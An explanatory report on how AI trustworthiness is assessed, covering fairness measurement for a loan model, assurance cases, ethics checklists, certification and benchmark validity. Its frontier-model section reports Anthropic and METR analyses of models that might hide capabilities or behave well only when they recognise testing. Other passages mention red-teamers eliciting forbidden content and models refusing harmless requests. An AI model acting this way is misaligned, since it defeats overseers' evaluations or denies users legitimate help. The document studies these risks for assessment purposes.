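The middle step causes the most trouble here, because the lender can't see whether a person it refused would have repaid. Suppose that of the 48 good payers it refused in group A, 40 got a loan elsewhere and repaid it, while only 6 of the 24 in group B did. The lender then knows of 472 good payers in group A and 222 in group B, and calculates that it approved 91.5 per cent of those in group A and 97.3 per cent of those in group B. The model seems to favour group B, although the true figure is 90 per cent for both. The error arises because other lenders turn group B away more often, which is itself a kind of unfairness, and so fewer of this lender's wrong refusals in group B are counted.

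A small gap between the groups may also be due to chance. In a sample of 240 good payers, a true rate of 90 per cent can easily come out as 86 or 94.

Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking an instrument's reliability (whether repeated measurements agree) and its construct validity (whether it measures the concept it claims to measure). A valid instrument should cover all the important parts of the concept and agree with other accepted measures of it. They also treat the consequences of using the instrument as part of its validity. For example, if the lender rewarded its staff for a high approval rate in group B, staff could achieve it by discouraging that group's weaker applicants from applying.

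According to Wallach and colleagues, people who evaluate AI often jump straight from the background concept to an instrument. Two teams may then publish "fairness scores" that disagree, and readers can't tell whether the teams measured different things or measured the same thing badly. Writing down the systematised concept helps readers tell which. It also lets people with no technical training object to the definition before anyone builds a test, and it would help with AI benchmarks, whose validity researchers often question.

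In this account's terms, VCIO's criteria correspond roughly to a systematised concept, and its indicators and observables to an instrument. People must negotiate each level, but there is no separate step for checking whether the finished instrument works, a weakness that could let a group agree unanimously on a bad proxy.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. If the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. The UK offshore industry adopted safety cases after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform (Porter, Habli and colleagues, *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2022). Regulators in aviation, defence and healthcare also use them when deciding whether to approve a system.

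Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. The main claim is at the top, the sub-claims that together support it are below, and evidence such as test results is at the bottom. Notes record the definitions and assumptions, and explain why the sub-claims are supposed to be enough. New evidence can defeat the argument, so it is not a proof. Its advantage over a single rating is that a critic can point to the exact link that fails.

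Porter and colleagues extend the method from safety to ethics. They offer a template called PRAISE and illustrate it with an imaginary driverless taxi service in a city centre. The template's main claim is that using the system for its intended purpose, in its intended context, will be ethically acceptable. They define "ethically acceptable" to mean that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system.

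The four principles from medical ethics supply the parts of the argument. Whoever writes the case works through them in this order:

1. Beneficence: list the groups the system affects and what each gains. For the taxis, these include passengers, pedestrians, workers, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council.
2. Non-maleficence: identify possible harms, reduce them, and record the risk that remains for each group. Porter and colleagues deal with discrimination here for practical reasons, although they accept that it is usually a matter of justice.
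3. Autonomy: record how the system limits people's control over their lives. One of their examples is a credit score that depends on arbitrary features that applicants can't control.
4. Justice: compare the benefits, risks and limits across the groups, and argue that the distribution is equitable.

Justice directly supports the main claim, and the other three principles support it indirectly, through justice. Transparency supports the whole argument, because nobody can assess it without information about the system and the people who made the decisions.

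For the loan model, the first two steps might produce this table.

| People affected | Benefit | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 480 good payers in group A | 432 get a loan | 48 don't |
| 240 good payers in group B | 216 get a loan | 24 don't |
| 120 in group A who would default | 84 avoid a debt they can't repay | 36 default |
| 160 in group B who would default | 112 avoid a debt they can't repay | 48 default |
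| The lender | Interest on 648 good loans | Losses on 84 bad ones |

The table shows that 72 per cent of all applicants in group A get a loan and repay it, and 6 per cent get one and default. In group B, the figures are 54 and 12 per cent. Group B as a whole therefore gets less of the benefit and twice the rate of harm, even though good payers have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do defaulters.

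Could a member of group B reasonably reject the model on this ground? The lender might answer that every alternative would also harm someone. A stricter cut-off, for example, would deny loans to people in group B who would have repaid them. The lender might also offer free debt advice or smaller first loans to reduce the harm of default. A regulator could then examine this argument and decide whether to accept it, which it could not do if it saw only a letter for "fairness" on a label.

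Porter and colleagues acknowledge several of the template's limits. They say it should support human judgement and be adapted with the people affected, and they warn against treating it as a checklist. They don't explain how to carry out the analysis at each stage, and they leave the question of responsibility to a separate argument. The definition of acceptability also depends on a hypothetical agreement. A lender that writes its own case has an interest in finding other people's objections unreasonable, so the choice of reviewer matters a lot.

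### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to adopt this kind of argument. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls for a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic publishes "risk reports", which have much the same structure but estimate how large a risk is instead of only arguing that it is acceptable.

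In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own aims in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". They described the report as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose, and published it with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

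The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August of that year, consists of eight numbered claims. Misalignment here means that a model has harmful aims or tendencies that its developers did not intend. The claims include these:

- the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they conceal;
- severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is very unlikely;
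- if such misalignment existed, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe;
- the company has considered enough of the ways in which harm could occur.

The claim that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely rests on four sub-claims, about experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. Two support only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely", and the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent. A single cause could undermine several of them at once. For example, if models recognise when they are being tested and behave well in response, both the test results and the experience with earlier models could be falsely reassuring. Anthropic acknowledges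 as a limitation of its argument that awareness of testing may be more widespread than it believes.

In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of July was low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and they placed much less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

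A rating of "low risk" would be the same whether good alignment training or limited capability keeps the risk low, but the reason affects how long the conclusion will hold. If the reason is alignment training, the conclusion may also hold for the next model. An argument based on limited capability weakens with each more capable model, so the developer needs a new argument before the old one fails.

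The review also shows how much an assurance case depends on access to the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could follow the argument but could not have discovered this. METR's access was also limited, since the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

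METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about models that automate AI research. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on this risk, and then wrote an updated review in anticipation of changes to the report. For the August report, METR had access to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These are separate claims, and a developer that had argued only that the risk was low could have missed the warning.

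## How do assessors use a framework to judge a system?

Assessors have to decide which of a framework's requirements apply to a system, what evidence to accept, and whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. In published assessments, they have made these decisions differently.

### A checklist that developers complete themselves

*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a checklist from the EU expert group (AI HLEG), has a section for each of the group's seven requirements. Most of the questions concern what an organisation has done. Under fairness, for example, it has to state whether it considered several definitions of fairness, consulted the affected communities about the right one, and chose metrics to test that definition. AI HLEG recommends that the team answering the questions include developers, lawyers, managers and the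 staff who will work with the system. The team can leave out questions that don't fit and add its own.

ALTAI also has a web version. According to Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, some of its questions are about the system, some lead to recommendations, and in others the organisation rates its own compliance with each requirement. Only the organisation can see the resulting chart of its seven ratings and list of recommendations. The tool has no pass mark, and the expert group does not guarantee that a system with good ratings meets the requirements. For example, a lender could report that it has never compared approval rates between groups and still give itself a high rating for fairness.

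Developers can also respond to a low rating with only a minor change. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes AgeX, a system that estimates age from dental X-rays. Its lowest ratings were 3.66 for human agency and oversight and 3.75 for societal and environmental well-being. The developers responded to the first by adding a disclaimer affirming their respect for human autonomy. For the second, they endorsed assessing and reducing the system's environmental footprint. They decided that the other five requirements called for no changes. The checklist drew their attention to human oversight, but a disclaimer doesn't help a user recognise a wrong estimate or overrule it.

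### Applying the list to an emergency brake

In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), Borg, Bronson and colleagues worked through the list for SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes for pedestrians. SMIRK's radar first detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if the network detects one. A "safety cage" rejects images that differ too much from the training data.

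The researchers imagined that a supplier, Company X, was developing SMIRK for a car manufacturer. Two of them drafted the answers, two others refined the draft with ethics in mind, and the remaining four checked the result from an industrial perspective.

The assessors considered many questions irrelevant to SMIRK. It doesn't communicate directly with the driver, so they set aside the questions about emotional attachment, accessible interfaces and explaining the system's limits to users. They left accessibility and driver communication to the car manufacturer. They excluded the question about redress because the driver remains responsible. They also excluded every question about society and the environment.

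Some of these exclusions are debatable. One planned version of SMIRK would retrain its neural network every night in every car, so the question about energy use seems relevant. Someone injured because the car braked for no reason would also want redress, whoever is legally responsible. Because the list lets assessors exclude such questions, two teams could reach different results before examining any evidence.

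For safety and security, Borg and colleagues relied mainly on certification under existing car industry standards, which supply the thresholds that ALTAI lacks. One of these, ISO 26262, defines risk by how severe the harm would be, how likely people are to be exposed to it, and how well a driver could control the situation.

SMIRK's designers also have to balance missed pedestrians against needless braking. The researchers treated needless braking as the main hazard because it could cause a rear-end collision, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses. Pedestrians might disagree if drivers came to rely on the system. ALTAI includes questions about accuracy and over-reliance, but no rule for choosing between the two errors.

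Fairness was similarly difficult because the list requires a definition but doesn't suggest one. Company X defined fairness as the absence of "unwanted bias" that systematically favours privileged groups, but someone still has to decide which bias is unwanted.

Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK could comply with ALTAI. But Company X is fictional, so many of its answers describe what a responsible supplier would do, such as consulting wheelchair users and training its staff. The study is better evidence that the questions make sense for a car supplier than that a real supplier would meet ALTAI's requirements. The researchers recommended separate versions of the list for different industries and stages of development, and less repetition, since most of the accountability questions overlapped with those on robustness or transparency.

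### A panel examines an emergency-call system

In Z-Inspection, a panel of experts from different fields assesses a system in the setting where people use it. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to a system that Copenhagen's emergency medical service began using in autumn 2020. The system monitors emergency calls and alerts dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers had been missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital, and each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by roughly 10 per cent.

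The panel considered two earlier studies. In the first, the system's developers and users tested it on recordings of 108,607 calls, of which 918 concerned cardiac arrests. It recognised a cardiac arrest after a median of 44 seconds, compared with 54 for dispatchers. But only 20.9 per cent of its alerts were correct, compared with 33 per cent of the dispatchers' suspicions.

In the second study, a randomised trial with 5,242 calls, the system again detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did alone. However, dispatchers who saw its alerts were not significantly better at recognising cardiac arrests than those who didn't. Testing only the model would not have shown this, because the result depended on how dispatchers responded to the alerts.

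About 30 people took part in the assessment, including doctors, lawyers, philosophers and engineers. They began by describing possible problems in their own words, so that the framework's categories wouldn't limit what they noticed. Four working groups then independently matched each problem to the EU group's principles and requirements, and a workshop combined their results into ten issues. The table shows four of them.

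| Issue | Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers don't know whether they should follow an alert | Respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| The system may work less well for callers with accents | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| False alarms could take ambulances away from other patients | Prevention of harm | Technical robustness and safety |
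| Nobody can explain why the system gave an alert | Explicability | Transparency |

The panel classed the system's lack of clear benefit as an issue of societal and environmental well-being, under the principle of prevention of harm. The issue would have fit more naturally under a principle of beneficence, but the EU guidelines don't have one.

Zicari and colleagues also identified nine tensions between values, including one between accuracy and the dispatchers' autonomy. If the system detects more cardiac arrests than dispatchers do, making them obey its alerts might save lives, but it would also reduce human control and send out more ambulances unnecessarily. The designers had chosen to accept more false alarms to miss fewer cardiac arrests, but the panel found no justification for the exact balance and called for a firm decision on it.

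The panel did not pass or fail the system. It gave five preliminary recommendations:

- explain the alerts to dispatchers;
- use more representative training data, or warn dispatchers when the system is unreliable;
- involve patients and callers in the redesign;
- study how the dispatchers' questions affect the system's accuracy;
- check with the authorities whether the system needs certification as a medical device.

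Z-Inspection also includes a step for verifying claims, which the panel left for a later paper. The panel had excluded the company that built the system to avoid a conflict of interest. It could confirm the trial's results from anonymised data, but it had no access to the model and so couldn't test it. The emergency service using the system took part in the assessment, and some of its staff were among the paper's authors, so the panel was more independent of the company than of the service.

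Trustworthy AI Lab describes one later use of the method, a pilot in 2022 and 2023 with the Dutch province of Fryslân, which uses satellite images to map heathland. But Zicari and colleagues were surprised by how hard it was, even for such a broad team, to match general guidelines to a particular case.

### Adding technical tests and field use

Singapore's AI Verify combines a checklist with testing software. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched it in 2022. It covers 11 principles, including robustness, fairness and human oversight, most of which are closer to the EU's requirements than to the EU's principles. For each principle, a company completes process checks and provides supporting documents. The software tests the model for fairness, explainability and robustness. The lender from the running example could use the software to compare error rates in groups A and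 B, and would have to document separately why it chose that comparison.

AI Verify produces a report but doesn't set ethical standards or a pass mark. The lender or its customers must decide whether a gap of, say, four percentage points is acceptable. Leaving that decision to them accurately reflects what a test can establish, but a reader could easily mistake a completed report for a favourable one.

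The original software tested models that classify or predict, but generative AI required other methods. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired testing firms with organisations using generative AI. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) mentions the pilot in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) as an example of other countries' investment in AI assurance, which involves checking whether AI systems are trustworthy.

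The pilot involved 17 deployers and 16 testing firms, and it mainly produced practical lessons about testing. Suitable test data rarely existed, so testers had to create realistic and difficult cases for each application. They learned more by examining intermediate steps than by checking only the final answers. For instance, a chatbot may give a wrong answer because it retrieved the wrong document or misread the right one, and these faults need different fixes. Because people couldn't read all the answers, many testers used language models to grade them, but they had to check the grades against human judgement.

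NIST's ARIA pilot (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) puts more emphasis on how people use a system. It tests an application at three levels. In model testing, evaluators check how it responds to prepared prompts. Red-teamers then try to make it break its rules, and ordinary users try it in realistic conditions. One scenario required a chatbot to discuss television series without revealing spoilers. Such a chatbot might pass model testing by refusing every direct request for an ending, but reveal the ending when a red-teamer asks for a "fan theory" and annoy ordinary viewers by refusing to name the cast.

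NIST combines evidence from the three levels in a measure called the Contextual Robustness Index. The pilot measured applications but did not certify them. Anyone using such an index to approve a product would have to choose a threshold and decide whether user satisfaction could make up for a leaked ending. The individual results would therefore be more useful to a buyer than a single total.

### How certification leads to a pass

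A certifier can't stop at recommendations, because it has to grant or refuse a certificate. The assessment catalogue of the Fraunhofer Institute, a German research organisation, shows how an assessor might get that far. Brunner, Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Framework for Ensuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, outline its approach. The catalogue has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and privacy. The assessment has four steps:

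1. Estimate the risk in each dimension, and drop those where it is low.
2. Examine the particular areas of risk within the remaining dimensions and set objectives for them.
3. Judge whether the measures taken are enough to achieve the objectives.
4. Check the results across all the dimensions together.

Brunner and colleagues build a framework on this catalogue. They divide the evidence into metrics, processes, documentation and technical methods. For the loan model, one objective might be to give good payers in groups A and B similar chances of approval. The metric would be the difference between their approval rates, with a target of no more than three percentage points (an invented figure). The lender would document why it chose this metric, test the model on new applicants and monitor the difference after release.

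The first step matters a great deal because nobody examines a dimension in detail after dropping it. Suppose the lender rates the risk to autonomy as low because a clerk can overrule the model. If the clerk is too busy to do so, the lender might never discover the problem during the assessment.

In the final step, assessors address conflicts, such as when an explanation reveals other customers' data. Brunner and colleagues also assess at the end whether the overall risk has fallen enough. An overall judgement could let excellent reliability offset poor transparency, unless the assessor also sets a minimum for each dimension.

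TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, offers certificates for AI systems. It developed its Trusted AI scheme with a software research centre in Hagenberg and the Johannes Kepler University in Linz, and the three have a joint venture called TRUSTIFAI. According to a press release from the venture, *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (APA-OTS, 2026), a company can start with an analysis of what it still lacks, then move on to technical inspections and finally certification by TÜV Austria. The inspections cover performance, robustness, reliability, secure software development, data protection and responsible use. Assessors mainly judge whether the evidence shows that the system has the quality needed for a defined use.

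Whether a system passes can depend on the amount of evidence. Suppose a certifier requires software to read the income on at least 90 per cent of payslips correctly, and wants 95 per cent confidence that it does. The software reads 92 per cent of a random sample correctly. If the sample has 1,000 payslips, the certifier can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is above 90 per cent, so the software passes. If it has only 200, the certifier can be equally confident only that the rate is above about 88 per cent, so the software fails. The certificate is also little evidence of how well the software reads payslips from a country that the sample didn't include.

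TRUSTIFAI's managing director argues that trust comes from verifiable evidence, not self-assessment. That is a fair criticism of ALTAI's ratings, but the press release includes no pass marks or failure figures. TÜV Austria also part-owns the venture that helps companies prepare for its certificate, so a buyer could reasonably ask how the two organisations keep their roles separate.

### What decides the result?

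The table compares how the six schemes reach a result.

| Scheme | What decides the result | Who sets the threshold | Can strengths offset weaknesses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | The organisation's rating of each requirement | The organisation, if anyone does | Within a requirement, but there is no total across them |
| Z-Inspection | The panel's agreement on specific issues and tensions | Nobody in advance; the panel advises and the system's owner decides | Only through an explicit discussion of the trade-off |
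| AI Verify | Process checks and test results, with no overall verdict | The company or the reader of its report | There is no total |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Objectives for each dimension with a significant risk | Those who set the objectives, according to the risk | Possibly, in the final check across dimensions |
| TÜV Austria | Evidence of the quality needed for a defined use | Not public in the 2026 press release | Not public in the 2026 press release |
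| ARIA | Measurements from three levels of testing, with no pass or fail | Whoever uses the results | Depends on how that person weighs them |

Assessors in all these schemes judge requirements, particular problems or test results. They don't score a system on a broad principle such as the prevention of harm; the principle is mainly there to explain why the things they judge matter. An owner who advertises a good result as proof that the system is "ethical" is therefore claiming more than the assessor examined.

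### Do different assessors reach the same result?

There is little direct evidence of how assessors use a framework, and what exists is discouraging. *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, September 2026) compares four assessments of a product recommender on a Norwegian platform for second-hand goods. Three researchers with different expertise each assessed the recommender alone, and two of the platform's senior employees completed a fourth assessment together. The researchers had first discussed the ALTAI framework and practised on one of its requirements.

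The scores still varied widely. One researcher gave transparency a zero, the other two gave it about 3, and the platform gave it about 4. One researcher gave fairness a zero and another gave it less than 1, while the third gave most requirements about 3. The assessors agreed somewhat more on technical robustness and safety, which generally scored low. If a customer had required at least a 2 for transparency, the recommender would have failed on one assessor's score and passed on the other three.

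Lack of information explains part of the variation. The platform had bought the recommender from a supplier, and even its senior staff couldn't answer several questions about how it worked. The tool had no "don't know" option, so everyone had to guess. A zero could mean that the assessor had found a serious problem or hadn't found any evidence. The platform also gave transparency one of its highest scores, even though it knew little about the product's internals.

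Better documents would not remove all the disagreement. Tokas and colleagues argue that assessors can in principle verify robustness and safety, but that fairness and societal well-being require value judgements on which informed people may differ. Kowald and colleagues similarly distinguish technical requirements, which may have established metrics, from human-centred ones, which often need more nuanced assessment. The Norwegian study can't show how much of the variation came from values, because the assessors also lacked information.

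The study covered only one product and four assessments, so it doesn't show how often ALTAI assessments disagree in general. Tokas and colleagues conclude that the scores should be used to start a discussion, not as measurements. They found the process useful for this, although the platform found it "very little useful" for evaluating the product's quality. Some recommendations suited the product poorly, such as adding a stop button to a shopping site.

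The studies of SMIRK and the Copenhagen system provide no comparable measure of disagreement, because each team combined its members' views into a single result. Consensus can correct individual mistakes, but it doesn't show whether another team would have reached the same conclusion. To find out, researchers could give two separate panels the same system and evidence, then compare the panels' findings before anyone discussed them.

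### Who checks the assessors?

The UK government has identified the quality of assessors as a problem. In its September 2025 roadmap, DSIT counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion a year, but said the quality of their services was unclear. Certificates of competence existed, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued them. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

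DSIT considered three ways to improve quality:

- **Professionalisation:** certify or register individual assessors who have the right skills.
- **Process certification:** approve a particular procedure, such as a test for bias.
- **Accreditation:** confirm that a whole firm is competent and impartial.

It chose to start with professionalisation because certifying procedures could suggest that experts agree on the best methods when they don't, and could make methods harder to update. Accreditation depends on technical standards that are still few and narrow. These reasons are sensible, but qualified people can still disagree. The three Norwegian researchers had relevant expertise but lacked information and a common way to interpret the questions.

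DSIT also recognises that assessors often can't get the information they need. Companies may want to protect trade secrets, or may not know what an assessor needs. Depending on the service, an assessor might need the training data, the model itself or only documents about how the company manages it. A secure environment could let an assessor run tests without taking a copy of the model. This might have helped the Copenhagen panel, which had to treat the system as a black box.

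Esther Mallowah of the British accountancy body ICAEW, quoted in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (ICAEW, 2025), points out that assessors can apply an existing international assurance standard, ISAE 3000, to AI, but she considers it open to debate whether that is enough. Such a standard can govern how an assessor gathers evidence and stays independent, but an assessor of the loan model would still need to know which measure of fairness to apply.

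In June 2026, a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, began work on DSIT's plan. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium is to spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics for assessors, defining the skills they need and listing the information that clients should give them. Professional certification would come later, probably starting with AI auditors.

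## Do test scores show that a model is trustworthy?

Human assessors can disagree widely about the same system, as they did about the Norwegian product recommender. Automated tests largely avoid this, because anyone who runs the same test in the same way should get roughly the same number. Researchers have therefore assembled large suites of benchmarks for language models, each a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model's score is good evidence of trustworthiness only if the benchmark measures what its name suggests and the model behaves in use as it did in the test.

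### COMPL-AI: from the AI Act to a score

In *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI tried to connect the EU's AI Act to benchmarks. They began with six principles that the Act takes from the EU expert group's guidelines, searched the Act for duties that concern the model itself, and derived 18 technical requirements. They then looked for existing benchmarks that matched these requirements. INSAIT reported 27 benchmarks in the suite when it came out in October 2024.

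| Principle | One of its technical requirements | How COMPL-AI tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None for the model alone | No test |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and predictability | Repeats questions with spelling errors, dialect or different wording |
| Privacy and data governance | Protection of users' privacy | Gives a person's name and checks whether the model supplies their email address |
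| Transparency | Disclosure that the user is talking to AI | Asks 74 questions, some of them misleading, about whether the model is human |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of discrimination | Checks whether the model's guess about a person's income depends on their sex |
| Social and environmental well-being | Avoidance of harmful content | Starts a sentence and checks whether the model continues it with abuse |

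The researchers found no way to measure some of the requirements. They had no adequate tool for explainability, since a language model's account of its own answer is often unreliable. Corrigibility, which here means how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results, has no agreed technical definition and depends on much more than the model. The researchers also couldn't access the training data to examine it.

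For other requirements, the tests were almost uninformative. Every model got a perfect score of 1.00 for protecting users' privacy. But without the training data, the researchers had to guess which personal details a model might have memorised, and a model that failed to produce those details may still have memorised others. The copyright test, which looked for passages from particular books, had the same weakness. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge this, but someone who saw only the privacy score would probably think the test had shown that the model protects privacy.

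One evaluation ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, with every result on a scale from 0 to 1. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84. The models differed most on robustness and safety (0.40 to 0.83). None scored above 0.68 for diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. High capability did not guarantee good results on other measures. Qwen1.5-72B had the second-highest capability score of the nine open models but the lowest score of all 12 for absence of discrimination, 0.37.

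It seems wrong to me that COMPL-AI counts tests of general knowledge, reasoning and coding towards a model's transparency score. It includes them because the Act requires developers to inform others about a model's capabilities and limitations, a duty COMPL-AI places under transparency. The results are useful information to disclose, but they don't measure whether the developer has disclosed it. A weak model whose developer described it honestly would therefore score lower for transparency than a strong model with a misleading description.

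The researchers do not claim that any score amounts to compliance with the Act, because nobody had yet set official thresholds. COMPL-AI's developers have still used it to warn buyers. In February 2025, LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models* reported that DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, did well at avoiding toxic text but lagged behind proprietary models on cybersecurity and bias.

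According to the *COMPL-AI* project page, ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI are working on a second version. They are replacing benchmarks that have become too easy or whose questions may have leaked into training data, and they plan to cover the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Scores from the two versions are not comparable even on the same benchmark, because the new software often scores a model's written answer where the old software used the probabilities the model gave to each option. The developers have also moved TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat falsehoods, from the capability requirement to a new one called "societal alignment".

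### TrustLLM and TrustGen

Unlike COMPL-AI, which is based on a law, the 2024 benchmark suite TrustLLM is based on the research literature. According to *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), TrustLLM sets out principles for eight dimensions of trustworthiness and uses more than 30 datasets to test 16 language models on six of those dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. It does not test transparency or accountability, which depend heavily on what the developer does. Proprietary models generally did better than open ones, although Llama 2 was competitive.

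TrustLLM uses fixed questions. *TrustLDM* (2026) criticises this approach because the questions can leak into training data and developers can tune their models to rank higher on the leaderboard. Some of the researchers behind TrustLLM later built TrustGen, which Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) present in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* as a test suite that can update itself. One part of the software collects new material, another turns it into test cases, and a third varies the wording and context. TrustGen covers language models, image generators and models that interpret images.

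Most models scored fairly well on TrustGen, and some open models matched or beat proprietary ones. Some models were too cautious and refused harmless requests. Huang and colleagues warn that a high score "does not imply that the models are reliable or trustworthy in all contexts".

### Do the benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

The most extensive evidence on construct validity comes from Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched 46,114 conference papers for new language model benchmarks and had 29 experts review the 445 that met their criteria. Only 8.1 per cent of these benchmarks concerned alignment.

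- 78.2 per cent of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions (47.8 per cent) were contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical example.
- 53.4 per cent gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended concept.
- 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.
- Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks.

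These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately well. The review covers only what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never showed that it was. But a buyer can't assume that it is. For example, Bean and colleagues mention questions from a school mathematics contest that bans calculators. The contest's designers chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

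Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated whether safety benchmarks simply measure general capability. They scored the capability of 26 chat models using the single factor that best explained the differences between the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. This factor accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

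Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68, and Ren and colleagues count anything below 0.4 as low. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on such a measure and present the result as progress in safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

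How much this matters depends on what the benchmark is used for. Someone deciding which safety research to fund wants to know what would improve anyway as models grow. The lender mainly wants a model that works safely, and may not care whether its safety comes from special training or from general intelligence. Even so, a benchmark that ranks models almost exactly by capability gives the lender little new information. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't prove a benchmark is good, since a benchmark that measured nothing would also have one.

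*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of analysis to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were kept for the main results. Two benchmarks that measure the same concept should rank models similarly, but for safety concepts such as bias and refusal, the rankings often had little in common. Benchmarks that used the same answer format tended to agree more than benchmarks said to measure the same concept.

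Two of their findings concern benchmarks that COMPL-AI uses. One is BBQ, a well-known test of bias. A typical question describes a man and a woman who both go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. They found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

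The other benchmark, part of a suite called DecodingTrust, has a model predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and compares the predictions for different groups. Its scores were more closely related to knowledge than to bias, and models with more knowledge tended to score lower. A likely reason is that models with more knowledge of real inequality predict a larger gap between groups. For a lender, that gap could be a real problem or a sign of accurate knowledge, depending on how the lender uses the model.

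Weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove that any of them is bad. Bias may consist of several things that need not occur together, as Desai and colleagues accept. Even then, a single "bias score" is misleading, because it suggests one quantity to measure.

### When one score rises and another falls

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested whether this makes models more trustworthy. They trained four open models with up to 7 billion parameters on a public dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers, then went through one of two kinds of preference training. The table shows the average relative changes over both stages.

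| Aspect | What the test asks of the model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Recognise 983 wrong actions as wrong | Improved by 31% |
| Toxicity | Continue sentences that invite abuse | Hardly any |
| Privacy | Keep a secret that the user has just shared | Leaks rose by 12% |
| Truthfulness | Answer 817 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy fell by 25% |
| Stereotypes | Reject 1,152 prejudiced statements | Agreement rose by 150% |

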